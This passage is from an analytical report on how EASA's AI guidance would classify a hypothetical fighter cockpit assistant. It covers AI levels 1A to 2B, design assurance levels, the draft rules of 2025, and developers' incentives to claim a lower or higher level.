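The rule on full capability points to level 2B, and it deserves more weight because EASA wrote it specifically for classification. The definition of an airborne system also supports the authority's position, because it covers items of equipment, and a page in a manual isn't one. An air traffic control provider could make a somewhat better argument, since procedures are part of the system in air traffic control.

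There is also a practical reason. A pilot with a missile inbound may switch the function on even if the manual forbids it, and an air force might lift the ban on the first day of a war. Pilots would then have a level 2B assistant that nobody had assessed at that level.

Technically deactivating the wingman manager would be a more convincing basis for 2A than banning its use. For bought-in models, EASA tells applicants to analyse unused functions and prepare to deactivate them. If restoring the wingman manager required new software and a new approval, 2A would be reasonable. A cockpit switch would not be enough. A code that ground crew enter before take-off is less clear, but if the squadron could use it without asking the authority, the assistant should stay at 2B.

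### What each level adds

Issue 02 lists 130 objectives in its chapter on proportionality, counting the supervised and unsupervised versions of one objective on labelled data as two. EASA marks each objective as applying from Level 1A, 1B or 2A upwards, or only at 2B, so a system that moves up a level keeps all its existing objectives and gains more.

Twenty-one of the 130 objectives concern the initial analysis of the system, including its safety, security and ethics. Another 63 concern AI assurance, which covers the data, the training, the finished model and the records it keeps. Most of these would be the same for an adviser as for a virtual co-pilot. The level matters most for the 44 objectives on human factors. The last two concern extra protection against any remaining risk.

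| Step | Main additions |
|---|---|
| From 1A to 1B | Eight objectives on explaining outputs to the user |
| From 1B to 2A | Feedback in time for the user to check or veto a decision or action, and new criteria for interfaces and the division of tasks |
| From 2A to 2B | Eight or nine objectives on teaming, including shared awareness, argument and changes to the division of tasks |

EASA considers existing rules on cockpit design sufficient for Level 1A. From Level 1B, the developer has to decide which outputs need an explanation, how detailed it should be and when the pilot should get it. EASA wants short explanations when time is critical, and accepts that an explanation during some emergencies would not help. It also counts what pilots learn about the system in training as a form of explanation, which it calls "latent explainability". A threat adviser could therefore recommend a turn in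 two words if its pilots had already learned how it weighs threats, and give the full reasoning after landing.

The step to 2A is modest by comparison, since EASA expects 2A systems to be about as complex as Level 1 systems.

The step to 2B is much larger. A note in Issue 02 applies all nine teaming objectives to collaborative systems, although EASA's explanation of one, on asking the user for a cross-check, refers partly to a duty of 2A systems. The others require behaviour that the developer must build and test. For example, the system must detect when a user under stress has fixated on one solution. EASA suggests signs such as the pace of the user's interaction or stress in the voice, but both might look alarming even when a fighter pilot is coping well.

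The interface also affects the total number of objectives that apply. Fourteen of the human factors objectives apply only if the system uses speech or gestures, so a developer who chose a touchscreen would avoid them at any level.

### How dangerous a failure would be

Criticality is separate from the AI level. Its scale is the design assurance levels, which run from A, for failures that could be catastrophic, to E, for failures with no effect on safety.

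The level on this scale also determines how many objectives a developer must meet. According to *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025), DO-178C, a standard for airborne software, has 71 objectives at level A, 69 at B, 62 at C and 26 at D, so moving from D to C more than doubles the number. A developer who replaced the learned wingman manager with rules would still have to meet a standard of this kind.

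A system with a low AI level can still need a high assurance level. EASA notes that even a 1A system could be safety-critical. Its own example, the Daedalean landing aid, is at the bottom of the AI scale, yet EASA assumes that it could contribute to failures classed as hazardous, one step below catastrophic. Such failures normally call for assurance level B, which is near the top of the assurance scale.

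EASA said in Issue 02 that it would at first accept no learned components at assurance levels A or B. For unsupervised learning, it would accept only level D. It set these limits because experience was limited and there were no agreed ways to meet some of the hardest objectives. An applicant can't avoid the limits by claiming a lower AI level.

In a civil aircraft, they would probably exclude the test assistant's replanner. A bad route at low altitude could lead the aircraft into a hill, which is catastrophic, so the replanner would be at assurance level A even though its AI level is only 2A. The developer might add a conventional terrain-warning system to catch bad routes. Aviation practice sometimes allows a lower assurance level for a part with such independent protection, but EASA ruled out this reduction for items within learned components.

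Assurance levels are harder to assign to the other two functions because civil safety assessments don't account for enemy action. If a wingman stops jamming at the wrong moment and a missile hits the fighter, a military authority has to decide whether to count the loss as a failure of the assistant or as a risk of war. If it counts as a failure, wingman management could be at level A, and so could the threat function, since a wrong recommendation can kill the pilot just as a wrong turn can. If only accidents count, both might be at C or D. That decision could affect the developer's workload more than the choice between 2A and 2B.

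### What the newer drafts would change

The draft rules of November 2025 would change little for the four packagings. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the draft covers supervised and unsupervised learning, and that reinforcement learning and knowledge-based systems will come later. Written rules for the wingmen and a test assistant trained by reinforcement learning would therefore still fall outside its scope.

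The ethics objectives may change more. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a slide deck by Waller that also promotes the draft rules, shows some of these objectives starting at Level 1 and others only at Level 2, and over-reliance moving from ethics to human factors. That move would be sensible for a fighter assistant, since the danger is that the pilot stops checking its recommendations.

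Proposed Issue 03 could undermine the rule-based packaging because it adds symbolic AI, also called logic- and knowledge-based AI. mefby reports that the draft counts a reasoning engine as AI if it draws its own conclusions from stored knowledge, but excludes traditional programs, in which people write every rule into the code and can trace it.

The rule about the nearest working jammer would stay outside the classification on that description. A planner that searches for the best assignment of wingmen to tasks might fall inside it, because Waller's definition of logic- and knowledge-based approaches includes "search and optimisation methods". That phrase describes such a planner well, even if the planner contains no learned model. If EASA's final text keeps that definition, replacing a learned wingman manager with an optimiser would no longer take the system out of the classification.

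The draft's Level 0 would also give developers a new reason to split a system, because sensor fusion might qualify for it if submitted separately. The fighter's fusion software would be a doubtful candidate, since Level 0 allows no link to a decision. The threat ranking depends on the software's tracks, and the recommendation depends on the ranking.

mefby describes a proposal to relax Issue 02's position on criticality. EASA could lower a system's required assurance level by one step if the system demonstrably made operations safer overall. The reduction would not be available for the most catastrophic failures, and a dedicated EASA board would judge each case. A threat adviser that clearly reduced losses might qualify for a move from B to C. The low-level replanner probably would not, because its worst failure is a crash.

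### Why a developer might aim low or high

The strongest incentive is to stay below 2B. For aircraft certification, EASA expected no change to the existing regulations for levels 1A, 1B and 2A. For 2B it expected to need new guidance, possibly new certification specifications, and revised rules on crews and operating procedures. The developer of a 2B product may therefore have to wait for parts of the process to be established, while a 2A developer can work largely within the existing one. In a fighter programme, the military authority would face the same gap and might have to write the missing requirements itself.

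EASA also wrote in 2024 that existing technology might be enough for levels 1 and 2A, but that 2B would probably need breakthroughs in communication and reasoning. Language models have improved a lot since then, so this is now a weaker reason to avoid 2B.

Developers are the first to classify their own systems, and a low level can be easy to justify. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) describes HaGen, a language-model tool that proposes combinations of hazards for safety analysts to consider. Its developers classify it as 1A because experts review every output and the model makes no decisions. Those are good reasons not to assign Level 2, but they don't distinguish 1A from 1B, where the user also makes every decision. 1A may well be the right level for HaGen, since it helps analysts explore hazards and doesn't recommend a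 course of action. But a fighter developer could give the same reasons for classifying the threat function as 1A, which would be one level too low.

Developers also have reasons to seek a higher level. Defence customers may see one as a sign of a more advanced product, a habit the Defense Science Board criticised in 2012. An air force that wants one pilot to lead eight wingmen, or to do without a second crew member, needs evidence that the machine can take over part of the work, and the 2B objectives require much of that evidence. A developer who plans to add wingman management later might prefer to build to 2B from the start, because adding it to an approved 2A assistant would raise the level and reopen the approval.

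Claiming too high a level is not always the cautious choice, because it can add prompts and interruptions to a busy cockpit. A replanner that only flies accepted routes doesn't need to argue with the pilot or renegotiate who does what, but it would have to do both if it were classified as 2B.
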